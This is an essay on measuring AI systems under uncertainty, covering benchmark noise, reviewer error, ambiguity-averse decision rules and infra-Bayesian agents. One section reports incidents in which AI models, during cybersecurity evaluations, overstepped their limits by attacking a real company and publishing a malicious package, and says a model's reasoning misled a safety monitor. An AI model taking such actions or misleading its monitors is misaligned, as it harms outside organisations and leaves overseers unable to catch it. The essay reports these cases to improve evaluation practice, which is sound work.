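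Two models with the same average score can differ in how consistently they answer the same question. Suppose one model always fails the same 3% of questions, while another has a 3% chance of failing any question on each try. Both average 97%. Over four tries, the first model answers 97% of questions correctly every time, while the second does so for only about 89%.

Miller separates these two sources of variation. The variance of the average score is

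(Var(x) + E[σ²])/n,

where x is a model's expected score on a task, and σ² is the variance between repeated tries at the same task. Asking each question K times divides the second term by K, and Miller recommends this as a way to reduce noise. That is good advice for estimating the average. But for a company that wants to automate payments, a system that gets the same payment right on Monday and wrong on Tuesday is a serious problem, and averaging the tries hides it. Whether this variation counts as noise or as an omission depends on what people want from the system.

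The 85.8% result probably exaggerates how unreliable these models are on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues built each family around a question that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, so the problem is probably also smaller for users who work only with text.

### A test with a false description of itself

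In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The evaluations were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model tries to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden information. The models were told in every prompt that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the exercise's fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it.

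A developer could calculate an ordinary standard error for the success rate in runs like these, but the calculation would wrongly assume that each run was the isolated exercise described in the prompt. More runs under the same conditions would have narrowed the confidence interval and might have harmed more organizations. The developer could find this mistake only by checking the test environment or what the models actually did.

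Anthropic reported in July that it had reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents. In August it found a fourth, in transcripts it had missed in its earlier search. A broader scan of about 481 million transcripts then found no further cases of similar severity.

The incidents also exposed a gap in Anthropic's alignment testing, which had not revealed the risk of misbehavior this severe. Anthropic says it had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope. It has since built a simulated version. Over 150 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action 82% of the time, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

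The sampling error on the 82% figure is about 6 points either way, but Anthropic gives larger reasons for caution. The automated auditor that runs the simulation tries to provoke bad behavior, and nobody knows how often such conditions arise in ordinary use. The models took harmful actions only after stating that something about the situation was fake, which was true of the simulation. The rate in deployment could therefore differ from 82% by far more than 6 points, and more simulated runs would not show by how much. Anthropic calls building representative alignment evaluations an open research problem.

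### When the reviewers are wrong

Holistic judgment, which considers the work as a whole, is also noisy and has gaps of its own. In METR's study, maintainers rejected nearly a third of the changes that their own projects had merged. When two of Bean and colleagues' reviewers coded the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Developers can measure and partly correct this kind of error. Let a be the share of work that is truly acceptable, f the share of acceptable work that reviewers reject, and g the share of unacceptable work that they accept. The share they accept overall is

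o = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)g, so a = (o − g)/(1 − f − g).

In the coding example, reviewers accepted two thirds of the 900 passing solutions. The table shows how the conclusion changes if they make mistakes.

| Acceptable work rejected (f) | Unacceptable work accepted (g) | Truly acceptable, of all 1,000 attempts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 60% | 30 points |
| 10% | 0% | 67% | 23 points |
| 10% | 20% | 60% | 30 points |
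| 32% | 0% | 88% | 2 points |

The last row uses the rate at which METR's maintainers rejected merged changes. With reviewers that strict, a rejection rate of one third would be almost entirely noise, so the developer would have no good evidence of a specification gap. METR's study still shows a gap because maintainers accepted only about 39% of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human-written ones. METR's adjustment also assumes that g is zero. If maintainers would have merged some unacceptable AI-written changes, the true gap is larger than 24 points.

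Omissions in the review are harder to correct. In the 2026 study, METR asked its maintainers to ignore missing tests because the agents had no instructions to write them. The maintainers also couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks. Even when a reviewer sees everything, some of it can mislead them. Anthropic's July report described the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. In later experiments, Anthropic edited the transcripts to make it clearer that the environment was real. Claude Mythos 5 mostly continued its attack until the evidence was unambiguous, and Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased. That reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors, which flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when it could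 not.

Like an anchor for a reward model, holistic judgment is most useful when its omissions differ from those of the score it checks.

### Reporting the two errors

A developer who has a score and wants to know how far to trust it can proceed as follows.

1. List what the score omits. Write down what people want from the system, preferably before seeing the result, and compare it with the tasks and the scoring rule. Note whether training used similar cases. Check what the test asserts about its own surroundings, for example by trying to reach the internet from inside the test machine.
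2. Have reviewers judge a random sample of passes as a whole, along with some failures. Include some work already known to be good and some known to be bad, without telling the reviewers which is which, to estimate f and g. Have two people review part of the sample independently. Ask for the reason behind each rejection, since some reasons may belong on the list from step 1. Where a system's explanations could sway the verdict, have some reviewers judge its actions without them.
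3. Compare the result with a test that other people designed, using different task sources and a different scoring method. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that benchmarks of the same ability should converge in their scores, while the pattern of correlations should also separate that ability from others. If training improves one test and leaves the other unchanged, as in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, the improvement may be specific to the first test. Agreement between the tests is weaker evidence, as it is between two anchors.
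4. Report the sampling error and the gap as separate figures. Combining them into one wide interval would suggest that more tasks could shrink all of it. Bean and colleagues also recommend stating which aspects of the target the benchmark excludes.

For the coding system, suppose reviewers accepted 67 of 100 passing solutions, rejected 10% of the known good work, and accepted none of the known bad work. The developer could report that the system passed 90% of 1,000 tasks, with a 95% interval from 88.1% to 91.9%. On separate lines, the developer could report that about 60% of solutions would be acceptable to reviewers, with an interval from 52% to 69%, or about 67% after allowing for the good work they rejected, and then list what neither the tests nor the reviewers examined, such as how the code behaves under real traffic.

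## Deciding with a set of probabilities

Reviewers can find that a score omits something without learning how much the omission matters. For instance, a developer may learn that a proxy leaves out security but have no data on how much speed people would give up for it. More tasks or labels of the original kind will not provide that data, and the developer still has to choose. Decision theory has several rules for such cases. Most replace the single probability distribution used in ordinary expected-value reasoning with a set of distributions, and different rules can lead to different choices.

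### Ellsberg's urns

Knight held that numerical probabilities do not apply when people don't know how often the relevant events occur. Sunstein (2024) recounts in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* that John Maynard Keynes independently insisted on the same distinction between risk and uncertainty in 1921. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage gave the standard Bayesian answer. If a person's choices satisfy certain axioms, the person chooses as if they assigned a single probability to each event and maximized expected utility. For anyone who accepts the axioms, Knight's distinction makes no difference to choice.

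Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described bets in which most people prefer known probabilities to unknown ones. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. A person wins $100 by drawing a ball of a chosen color. Most people do not mind which color they bet on, but they prefer to draw from the urn with known contents. If they prefer the known urn when betting on red, their probability of drawing red from the unknown urn must be below one half. By the same reasoning, their probability of drawing black from it must also be below one half. But the two probabilities have to add up to 1, so no single probability of red can explain both preferences.

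Ellsberg's other example uses one urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion.

| Bet | Red drawn | Black drawn | Yellow drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people prefer "red" to "black", and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". Each time they choose the bet whose chance of winning they know, which is 1/3 for "red" and 2/3 for "black or yellow". This violates Savage's sure-thing principle, which requires people choosing between two options to ignore any event in which both pay the same. Since both bets in each pair pay the same if yellow is drawn, someone who prefers "red" to "black" should also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow".

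People might make such choices carelessly, so Ellsberg put the same choices to leading economists and statisticians and let them reconsider. Some never violated the axioms. Others, including Savage, violated them and kept their choices even after they understood the conflict. A minority deliberately preferred the unknown odds, a preference Ellsberg considered equally reasonable.

According to Ellsberg, many people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates indicate. The rule Ellsberg proposed scores an option as

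ρ × (expected utility under the best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (lowest expected utility in the set),

where ρ is the person's confidence in the estimate, between 0 and 1.

### Maxmin expected utility

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper they published as an article in 1989, give the best-known rule. It scores an option f by its lowest expected utility over a set C of probability distributions:

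J(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)].

If a person thinks the share of red balls in the unknown urn is between 40% and 60%, either bet on that urn has a worst expected payoff of $40. The known urn gives $50, so the person chooses it for both colors. (This treats utility as equal to dollars.)

Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the rule from axioms, most of them standard. The main change is a weaker independence axiom. In the standard theory, a person who prefers f to g must also prefer a mixture of f and h to the same mixture of g and h, whatever h is. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when h has the same outcome in every case, because other mixtures can provide a hedge. For example, a person could toss a fair coin and bet on red if it lands heads and black if it lands tails. The chance of winning is then 50% whatever the unknown urn contains, although neither bet alone has known odds. Gilboa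 and Schmeidler also assume uncertainty aversion, which means that a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either one.

They prove that choices satisfy the axioms exactly when they follow the maxmin rule for some set C. The set is unique unless the person is indifferent between all options. An observer could therefore recover C from enough choices, but the axioms don't specify which set a person should adopt.

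### The same choice under three rules

In the running example, suppose the developers know that each unit of x adds 2 to an option's value. They also know that z matters, but only that each unit of it changes the value by some weight w between −3 and 0. Option A is the optimizer's choice from before, with x = 4 and z = 4. Its listed value, which leaves out z, is 8. Option B is an ordinary option with x = 1 and z = 0.5, so its listed value is 2.

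| Option | Value | If w = −3 | If w = −1.5 | If w = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 + 4w | −4 | 2 | 8 |
| B | 2 + 0.5w | 0.5 | 1.25 | 2 |

When any weight in the range is possible, the maxmin rule is the same as maximin. It picks B because B's worst value is 0.5 and A's is −4. A developer who treats all weights in the range as equally likely picks A, because A's expected value is 2 and B's is 1.25.

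Minimax regret, a rule Savage proposed, also picks A. It picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is the difference between an option's value and the value of the best option under the same weight. A's largest regret is 4.5, when w = −3, and B's is 6, when w = 0.

The agreement between minimax regret and the uniform prior adds no support for A. With two options whose difference in value changes linearly with w, both methods always pick the option that is better at the midpoint of the range. With more options, minimax regret can change its pick when an option is added, even if it does not pick the new option. For example, an option C with a listed value of 1 that lowers z by 2 units is worth 1 − 2w. Adding C makes the largest regrets 11 for A, 6.5 for B and 7 for C, so minimax regret now picks B instead of A.

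The true weight in the running example is −3, so B is the better choice. Maximin leads to the right choice here only because the true weight is at the pessimistic end of the range. If the true weight were −1, A would be worth 4 and B only 1.5.

A is better than B whenever w is above about −1.71. A developer could therefore ask people who understand both speed and security to compare A and B directly before arguing about rules. A reliable answer would settle the choice even if the exact value of w remained unknown.

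### Giving less weight to unlikely models

Maximin takes every distribution in the set fully seriously and ignores every distribution outside it. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, surveys softer criteria, several of which have the form

min over p of { E_p[u(f)] + c(p) },

where c(p) is a penalty for considering distribution p. Maxmin is the special case with a penalty of 0 inside the set and an infinite penalty outside it.

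Hansen and Sargent's multiplier preferences start from one reference model q and set c(p) = λ × R(p‖q), where R is relative entropy, another name for KL divergence. The score is then

−λ log E_q[exp(−u(f)/λ)].

The pessimistic reward scores discussed earlier come from this formula. The more the decision-maker trusts q to be correct, the larger λ is.

The smooth ambiguity criterion of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005) needs a probability μ(p) for each model p. It scores an option as

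Σ μ(p) × φ(E_p[u(f)]),

where φ is an increasing function. If φ is a straight line, the criterion reduces to ordinary expected utility. If φ is concave, so that it rises more and more slowly, the criterion penalizes options whose expected utility differs greatly between models.

With φ(v) = −exp(−v/θ), options have the same ranking as under

−θ log Σ μ(p) exp(−E_p[u(f)]/θ).

Hansen and Sargent derive this expression by penalizing departures from a baseline prior over models according to their relative entropy. The expression resembles the multiplier formula, but the exponential applies to each model's average instead of to each outcome. If there is only one model, the smooth criterion adds no penalty for variation in outcomes beyond what the utility function already includes, while the multiplier criterion does.

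Applied to options A and B, with all weights between −3 and 0 equally likely under μ, the smooth criterion gives these scores:

| θ | Option A | Option B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.70 | 1.25 | A |
| 8 | 1.26 | 1.24 | A |
| 2 | −0.41 | 1.20 | B |

The choice changes when θ is about 7.7. If the best estimate is w = −1.5, Ellsberg's rule switches from choosing B to choosing A when confidence in that estimate exceeds 6/7. Both criteria therefore allow a compromise between maximin and the uniform prior, but the developer has to set an extra parameter.

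### Doubt that any stated model is right

None of the rules so far specifies whether a developer is unsure which of several stated models to believe or suspects that all of them are wrong, and this distinction matters for specification gaps. Hansen and Sargent show that if the unknown states are a model's parameters, the usual axioms for multiplier preferences represent doubt about the prior and not about the models themselves.

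Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2021), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, treat the two doubts separately. They call the stated models "structured", because people have substantive reasons for proposing them, and write Q for the set of them. All other distributions are "unstructured" and serve only to guard against error. The criterion is

V(f) = min over p of { E_p[u(f)] + min over q in Q of c(p, q) },

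where c(p, q) measures how far p lies from the stated model q. The set Q represents ambiguity, and c determines how much the person fears misspecification. If c(p, q) = λ × R(p‖q), this becomes

V(f) = min over q in Q of { −λ log E_q[exp(−u(f)/λ)] }.

The person computes a multiplier score under each stated model and takes the lowest.

Suppose a study of users narrows the weight on z to between −1 and 0. Option A is now worth at least 4 and option B at least 1.5, so maximin picks A. But the study is mistaken, and the true weight is still −3. Suppose also that each stated model predicts normally distributed variation around an option's average value, with a standard deviation of 4 for A and 0.5 for B. The multiplier score is again the mean minus the variance divided by 2λ, which gives

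A: 4 − 8/λ
B: 1.5 − 0.125/λ.

A wins by 3.2 to 1.49 at λ = 10, but B wins by 1.44 to 0 at λ = 2. A developer who distrusts the study enough would avoid the bad option, even though none of the stated models contains the true weight.

This protection depends on A's larger predicted variation. If A also had a standard deviation of 0.5, it would beat B at every λ. The criterion increases caution where the stated models predict a wide spread of outcomes, but that spread may have little to do with where the models are wrong.

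Suppose a person always follows the stated models when they all agree that one option has at least as high an expected utility as another. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues also prove that, within this framework, such a person must use the maximin rule. Applying maximin to a list of models therefore allows for doubt about which model is right, but adds no caution in case all of them are wrong.

Adding models to Q cannot raise the value of the best option if c stays the same, because the minimum is then taken over more distributions. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues note that a larger Q may also reduce the fear that every model in it is wrong. That would justify a larger λ, which could outweigh the added ambiguity.

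### Aiming for a target

A developer may need only an option that meets a chosen target, not the best one. The economist Herbert Simon called accepting such an option satisficing. Robust satisficing picks the option that meets the target under the widest range of conditions. It requires a target, a set of possible conditions and a way to measure the size of any part of that set.

Info-gap theory, which Yakov Ben-Haim developed, measures width as distance from an estimate. It needs a best estimate, a target and a family of ranges that grow outward from the estimate. It needs neither probabilities nor a limit on how wrong the estimate could be. With ŵ as the estimate, an option's robustness is

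the largest h such that the option meets the target for every w within h of ŵ.

The table compares the options for three targets. The middle columns give the share of the range from −3 to 0 in which each option meets the target. The last two columns give the info-gap robustness around an estimate of −1.5.

| Target | A, share of range | B, share of range | A, error tolerated | B, error tolerated |
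|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 100% | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 58% | 67% | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 54% | 33% | 0.125 | Misses target at the estimate |

Both versions pick B for targets of 0 and 1, and A for a target of 1.5. The choice of target therefore affects the decision as much as the choice between maximin and a uniform prior did before. A target of 0 is reasonable if the current system is worth 0 and the developer mainly wants to avoid making things worse. A developer who picks a target because it favors the option they already prefer learns nothing from the calculation.

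Measuring a share of the range treats equal lengths as equally important, much as a uniform prior does. Info-gap avoids this but depends on the estimate. With an estimate of −0.5 and a target of 0, option A tolerates an error of 1.5, but the true weight is 2.5 away from the estimate, and the calculation doesn't indicate how large an error to expect. Info-gap is more useful when the estimate is based on some evidence than when it is only a guess.

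### Arbitrary sets

Bayesians object that these rules replace one arbitrary prior with an arbitrary set. The example supports this objection. Maximin would pick A if the lower end of the range were −1.7 instead of −3, and minimax regret would pick B if it were −3.5. The labels collected without z give no basis for choosing among these ranges.

One reply is that a single prior can be just as arbitrary. Formenti relays an argument by Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler that people sometimes have neither frequencies nor symmetries to base a prior on. In that case, they argue, people may do better to admit that their information does not single out one prior than to pick one for the sake of coherence. This is a good reason not to insist on the uniform prior in the example, but it does not supply a better range.

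Hansen and Sargent accept that the axioms do not determine the penalty on alternative priors, just as the axioms of expected utility do not determine a person's utility function. They suggest examining the worst-case prior that a calculation produces. For option A, the smooth criterion shifts the average weight on z from −1.5 to −1.65 with θ = 20, and to about −2.5 with θ = 2. A developer who finds −2.5 far too pessimistic has a reason to use a larger θ.

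Data can sometimes justify a set. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, considers a set that has at least a 95% chance of containing the true state. The option with the best worst case over that set then has at least a 95% chance of doing no worse than that worst case. If developers had such grounds for the range from −3 to 0, they could be 95% confident that B is worth at least 0.5. Conformal prediction builds sets that contain the truth at a chosen average rate, but it requires past cases in which someone observed the true state. Developers rarely have a record of the true weights of considerations they omitted.

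### Dynamic inconsistency

A person who uses a set of probabilities may make a plan and then want to abandon it after learning something, even though they knew in advance what they might learn. For example, before a ball is drawn from the urn with three colors, the maxmin rule values "black or yellow" at $67 and "red or yellow" at $33, its worst case. Someone then draws a ball and reveals only whether it is yellow.

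If it is yellow, both bets pay $100. If it is not, the person updates every distribution in the set. The probability of black now ranges from 0 to 2/3, and the probability of red from 1/3 to 1. The first bet is now worth $0 in the worst case and the second $33, so the person would pay up to $33 to switch to the bet they had rejected. A Bayesian with a single prior would never want to switch, because updating that prior preserves the original plan.

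One solution is to commit to a complete plan at the start, as Hansen and Sargent do, which turns a problem with many dates into a single choice. A developer can commit by writing the plan into software, but a team that is free to revise its decisions may not keep to the plan.

Another solution is to enlarge the set until plans and later choices agree. For the urn, this means pairing every possible chance of yellow with every possible chance of red given that the ball is not yellow. The set then includes an urn with only red balls, although the person knows that just 30 of the 90 are red. "Black or yellow" now has a worst case of $0, so the person picks "red or yellow" from the start. The choices are consistent, but only because the calculation no longer uses the known number of red balls.

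A third approach is to predict one's own later choices and plan around them, which can mean refusing free information. None of these approaches is fully satisfying. The problem matters more for an agent that learns at every step than for a developer making a single release decision.

The statistician Howard Raiffa made a related objection in 1961. He compared two arrangements in which a coin toss decides the bet. The first gives "red" for heads and "black or yellow" for tails, and the second gives "black" for heads and "red or yellow" for tails. Both win with probability one half whatever ball is drawn, yet the first combines the two bets most people prefer. Raiffa concluded that the preferences were mistaken. Ellsberg answered that combining the bets had changed the choice. The maxmin rule supports Ellsberg's answer, because "black" and "red or yellow" each have uncertain odds alone but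 hedge each other, so the odds of the combination are certain.

### Paralysis

A set of probabilities can also leave a person unable to choose. If developers prefer one option to another only when it is better under every weight in the range, they cannot rank A and B, since each is better for some weights. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues accept that such a ranking is incomplete and use it only to represent what a person can defend to others. For actual choices, they add a principle of caution, under which a person prefers a guaranteed outcome to an uncertain option unless the incomplete ranking supports the uncertain one. Their full criterion follows from this principle and can rank any two options.

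A cautious rule like maximin can also cause paralysis. Suppose the developers could also leave the system unchanged, which has a value of 0. If the range for w extended below −4, B's worst case would be negative, so developers using maximin would keep the current system. If the range had no lower limit, they would reject every option that raised z at all, however large its benefits.

Sunstein argues that removing the worst case is a poor rule when doing so would impose high risks and costs, remove large benefits or create uncertain risks of its own. The last point also applies to leaving the system unchanged, which is assumed to be worth exactly 0. The current system may have neglected considerations too, so a fair comparison should give it a range of values that accounts for them.

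Hansen and Sargent reject the view that acknowledging uncertainty should make decisions more passive. Their criteria weigh a best guess against bad outcomes, and the strength of the penalty sets the balance. In the example, the smooth criterion picks A at θ = 20 despite its much worse worst case. Paralysis is therefore a serious objection to maximin over very wide ranges, but a much weaker one to the softer criteria.

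### A fixed list of states

All of these theories use a fixed set of possible states of the world and a fixed utility function. An option assigns an outcome to each state, and the utility function gives each outcome a number. The criteria differ only in how they treat probabilities over the states. The developers could make the choice in the worked example because they had already named z and made its weight part of the description of the world.

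If nobody had named z, A would appear to be worth 8 and B 2 in every state. The maxmin, smooth and multiplier scores would all be 8 for A and 2 for B, for any set of distributions and any strength of penalty, and A would have no regret. Every rule would therefore pick A, which is actually worth −4.

Formenti compares misspecification to Savage's distinction between the "small world" a person has described and the "grand world" they have not. The comparison describes the worry well, but the unstructured models are still probability distributions over the small world's states. Quiggin (2023), in *Daniel Ellsberg has died*, proposes that all ambiguity can be traced to limited awareness. If so, a wide set of probabilities may reflect a person's suspicion that their list of states is incomplete. But it cannot add a missing state to the list, and choosing without a full list of outcomes needs other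 methods.

Relative entropy adds a further limit, even for states on the list. As with the pessimistic reward scores, the penalty is infinite for any distribution that gives positive probability to an event the reference model rules out. An event that every stated model rules out therefore has no effect on the criterion, however much the person fears misspecification.

Suppose an option is worth 0 except in one event, where it loses 100, and let λ = 5. If the only stated model gives the event a probability of one in a million, the option's score is about −31. If the model gives it a probability of zero, the score is 0, and lowering λ does not change this.

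A different distance would not fully solve the problem within Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues' theory. One of their axioms requires indifference between two options if every stated model gives probability 1 to their having the same outcome. To satisfy it, a penalty must be infinite for any distribution that gives positive probability to an event all the stated models rule out. The Wasserstein distance violates the axiom because it lets an adversary move probability onto a catastrophe that the models all rule out. A developer who wants to keep the axiom needs each listed danger to have some probability, however small, in at least one stated model.

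## Learning agents that plan for Knightian uncertainty

The decision rules covered so far rank options for a single choice. A learning agent makes many choices, and each one affects what it observes and what it can do next. It therefore needs methods to plan against a set of possible environments and to update that set. Researchers have developed both, mostly for uncertainty about how the environment behaves. These methods may not help with a specification gap, which is a fault in the reward.

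### Planning against the worst environment in a set

Reinforcement learning usually models the environment as a Markov decision process. The environment is always in some state, and the agent's action determines a reward and the probabilities of the next state. A robust Markov decision process replaces the exact probabilities with a set U(s, a) for each state s and action a. The agent works backward from the last step and assumes the worst member of the set each time:

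V(s) = max over a of min over P in U(s, a) of { r(s, a) + E_P[V(s′)] },

where s′ is the next state and V(s) is the total reward the agent can guarantee from s onward.

Suppose a machine runs for two days, earning 2 a day if run fast and 1 if run slowly. Running it slowly never breaks it, but running it fast breaks it overnight with an unknown probability between 10% and 60%, and a broken machine earns nothing. Breakage no longer matters on the second day, so a working machine should then run fast and earn 2. Running fast on the first day guarantees an expected total of only 2 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.8, while running slowly guarantees 1 + 2 = 3, so the robust plan is to run slowly on the first day and fast on the second. A planner that used the midpoint probability of 35% would run fast on both days, because it would expect to earn 3.3.

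The worst case applies separately to each state and action, so the agent never wants to abandon its plan. This solves dynamic inconsistency by enlarging the set of probabilities, but the agent may then guard against combinations of worst cases that it knows are impossible.

The agent also needs a way to obtain the set. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, explain that most work on learning in this setting assumes that each set contains everything within some distance of a central model, and that the agent trains in that central model, typically a simulator. An agent that has to learn from the real world has no such simulator.

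### How a Bayesian learner becomes confidently wrong

A Bayesian agent starts with a prior over possible environments and updates it. If the true environment has positive prior probability, the agent's predictions eventually match what happens under its own policy. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, shows what can happen otherwise. An agent watches coin flips and assumes that they are independent, with an unknown bias that is equally likely to take any value. After h heads in n flips, it gives the next flip a probability of heads of

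(h + 1)/(n + 2).

If the flips alternate between heads and tails, the agent's estimate settles at 1/2, which misses the pattern but is right on average. Suppose instead that the flips come in runs that double in length: 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on. After 2,047 flips, the agent has seen 1,365 heads. It estimates the bias at 66.7%, with a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point, but the next 2,048 flips are all tails. By the end of that run its estimate is 33%, and the next 4,096 flips are all heads. More data keeps narrowing the agent's uncertainty, but its estimate never settles.

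Gelb argues that real environments nearly always lie outside the hypothesis space, because the world contains the agent and is more complex than anything the agent can compute. One commenter objected that a learner can sometimes identify a process it cannot simulate. The reply was that such cases are contrived. Nobody is likely to find a hypothesis space that people can write down, that an agent can learn, and that contains an exact description of the universe.

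### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

Infra-Bayesianism, developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, lets a hypothesis describe the environment only partly. Their *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* gives the example of a sequence in which every other bit is 0. A hypothesis can be the set of all probability distributions with that property. These distributions agree about half the bits and differ in every possible way about the rest, so the agent can use the pattern without modeling the other bits.

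The value of a plan under such a hypothesis is its lowest expected reward over the distributions in the set, called its lower expectation. This is the maxmin rule again. Diffractor and Vanessa call the imaginary adversary that picks the distribution "Murphy". An agent can also put ordinary prior weights on several such hypotheses. If each contains just one distribution, the theory reduces to Bayesian learning.

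Gelb uses a betting game to show that a set of distributions can express something a single distribution cannot. Omega, an excellent predictor, knows the answers to two independent yes-no questions, and each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. Omega also knows how its opponent would answer each question, and chooses which one to ask. The opponent can either decline to bet or bet on an answer, gaining $1.10 if the answer is right and losing $1 if it is wrong.

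Under any single distribution, one answer to the question asked has a probability of at least 50%. A Bayesian agent that assumes its bet does not affect the truth therefore expects to gain at least $0.05 and always bets. But it would answer both questions correctly only a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, Omega asks one it gets wrong, so its average result is 0.25 × $1.10 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.475. An infra-Bayesian agent can use a set that contains every way Omega might choose. Every bet then has a negative lower expectation, so the agent declines.

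Critics of infra-Bayesianism doubt that partial descriptions solve the practical problem, because the ones an agent needs to act well in the real world may still be too detailed for anyone to write down or compute.

### An update that keeps the value of ruled-out branches

An agent with a set of distributions also needs an update rule that doesn't make it abandon good plans. Diffractor and Vanessa illustrate the difficulty with a fair coin. The agent sees how the coin lands, says "heads" or "tails", and receives a reward that depends on which of two environments it is in. It assigns no probabilities to the environments.

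| Coin | Agent's answer | Reward in COPY | Reward in REVERSE HEADS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | "heads" | 1 | 0 |
| Heads | "tails" | 0 | 1 |
| Tails | "heads" | 0 | 0.5 |
| Tails | "tails" | 1 | 0.5 |

Always saying "tails" has an expected reward of 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, so its worst case is 0.5. Matching the coin has expected rewards of 1 and 0.25, so its worst case is 0.25. No other plan without randomization has a worst case above 0.25, so the best plan is always to say "tails".

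Suppose the coin lands heads. If the agent discards the tails branch, "heads" earns 1 or 0 and "tails" earns 0 or 1. Both have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow the plan.

The infra-Bayesian update avoids this by storing two things for each environment. One is a measure m, which gives the probability of each history still possible and need not add up to 1. The other is an offset b, which is the expected reward from branches that observations have ruled out. After an observation L, the update is

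(m, b) → (m restricted to L, b + expected reward under m outside L).

The agent would have said "tails" if the coin had landed tails. The offset is therefore 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS.

| Answer after seeing heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "heads" | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

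The agent says "tails", as planned. A final rescaling sets the lower expectations of the constant rewards 0 and 1 to 0 and 1, respectively. Here it subtracts 0.25 and doubles the result, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

This update also removes the reversal in Ellsberg's urn with three colors. After learning that the ball is not yellow, the person still values "black or yellow" at $67 and "red or yellow" at $33, so they have no reason to switch. Unlike the enlarged set, the update keeps the known number of red balls. However, a choice now depends on rewards in situations that can no longer occur, which some people will find unreasonable.

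### A proof-of-concept agent

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working agent of this kind. It handles small problems without states, such as bandits, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several arms and each arm gives a random reward. The agent stores a set of distributions by its extreme points, much as a polygon can be described by its corners. Given a single distribution, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four test environments.

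Their adversarial bandit has two arms that pay 1 or 0. Before each pull, an unknown process sets new payout probabilities, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. Past payouts don't help predict the next one. The infra-Bayesian agent always picks the second arm, which guarantees an average payout of at least 0.4 per pull. Its regret relative to the best policy for the true environment is at most 0.3 per pull, compared with up to 0.5 for always picking the first arm.

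Each Bayesian agent in this test was certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, which led some of them to pick the first arm. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform prior would also have picked the second arm. The test shows that a Bayesian agent's choice depends on its prior, which the ranges don't determine, but it doesn't show that reasonable priors do badly.

In their other bandit, the agent can learn. One arm pays out 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agent does not know which is which. In "risky" worlds, the better-paying arm also has a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm pays more, but no probability to the world being risky. The table compares it with Bayesian agents that maximize expected reward.

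| Risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

Bayesian agents that used Thompson sampling, which means acting on a hypothesis drawn at random from their current beliefs, had similar trouble when their prior was wrong. They had a catastrophe rate of 64.5% and a median regret of 595.2.

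The figures imply 100 pulls per run and a 1% chance of the large loss on each pull of the trapped arm. The infra-Bayesian agent learns which arm gives a reward more often and then avoids it, because that arm would be the trapped one in a risky world. In mostly safe worlds, it therefore used the worse arm for about 99 of 100 pulls in a typical run.

A moderately cautious Bayesian agent would have done the same. If it assigns probability α to a risky world, the better-paying arm has an expected value of 0.7 − 10α per pull, and the other arm 0.3. A Bayesian agent that knew which arm was which would therefore avoid the trap whenever α exceeded 4%. The large gap in the table comes from giving the Bayesian agent a prior of 1% when the true probability was 99%.

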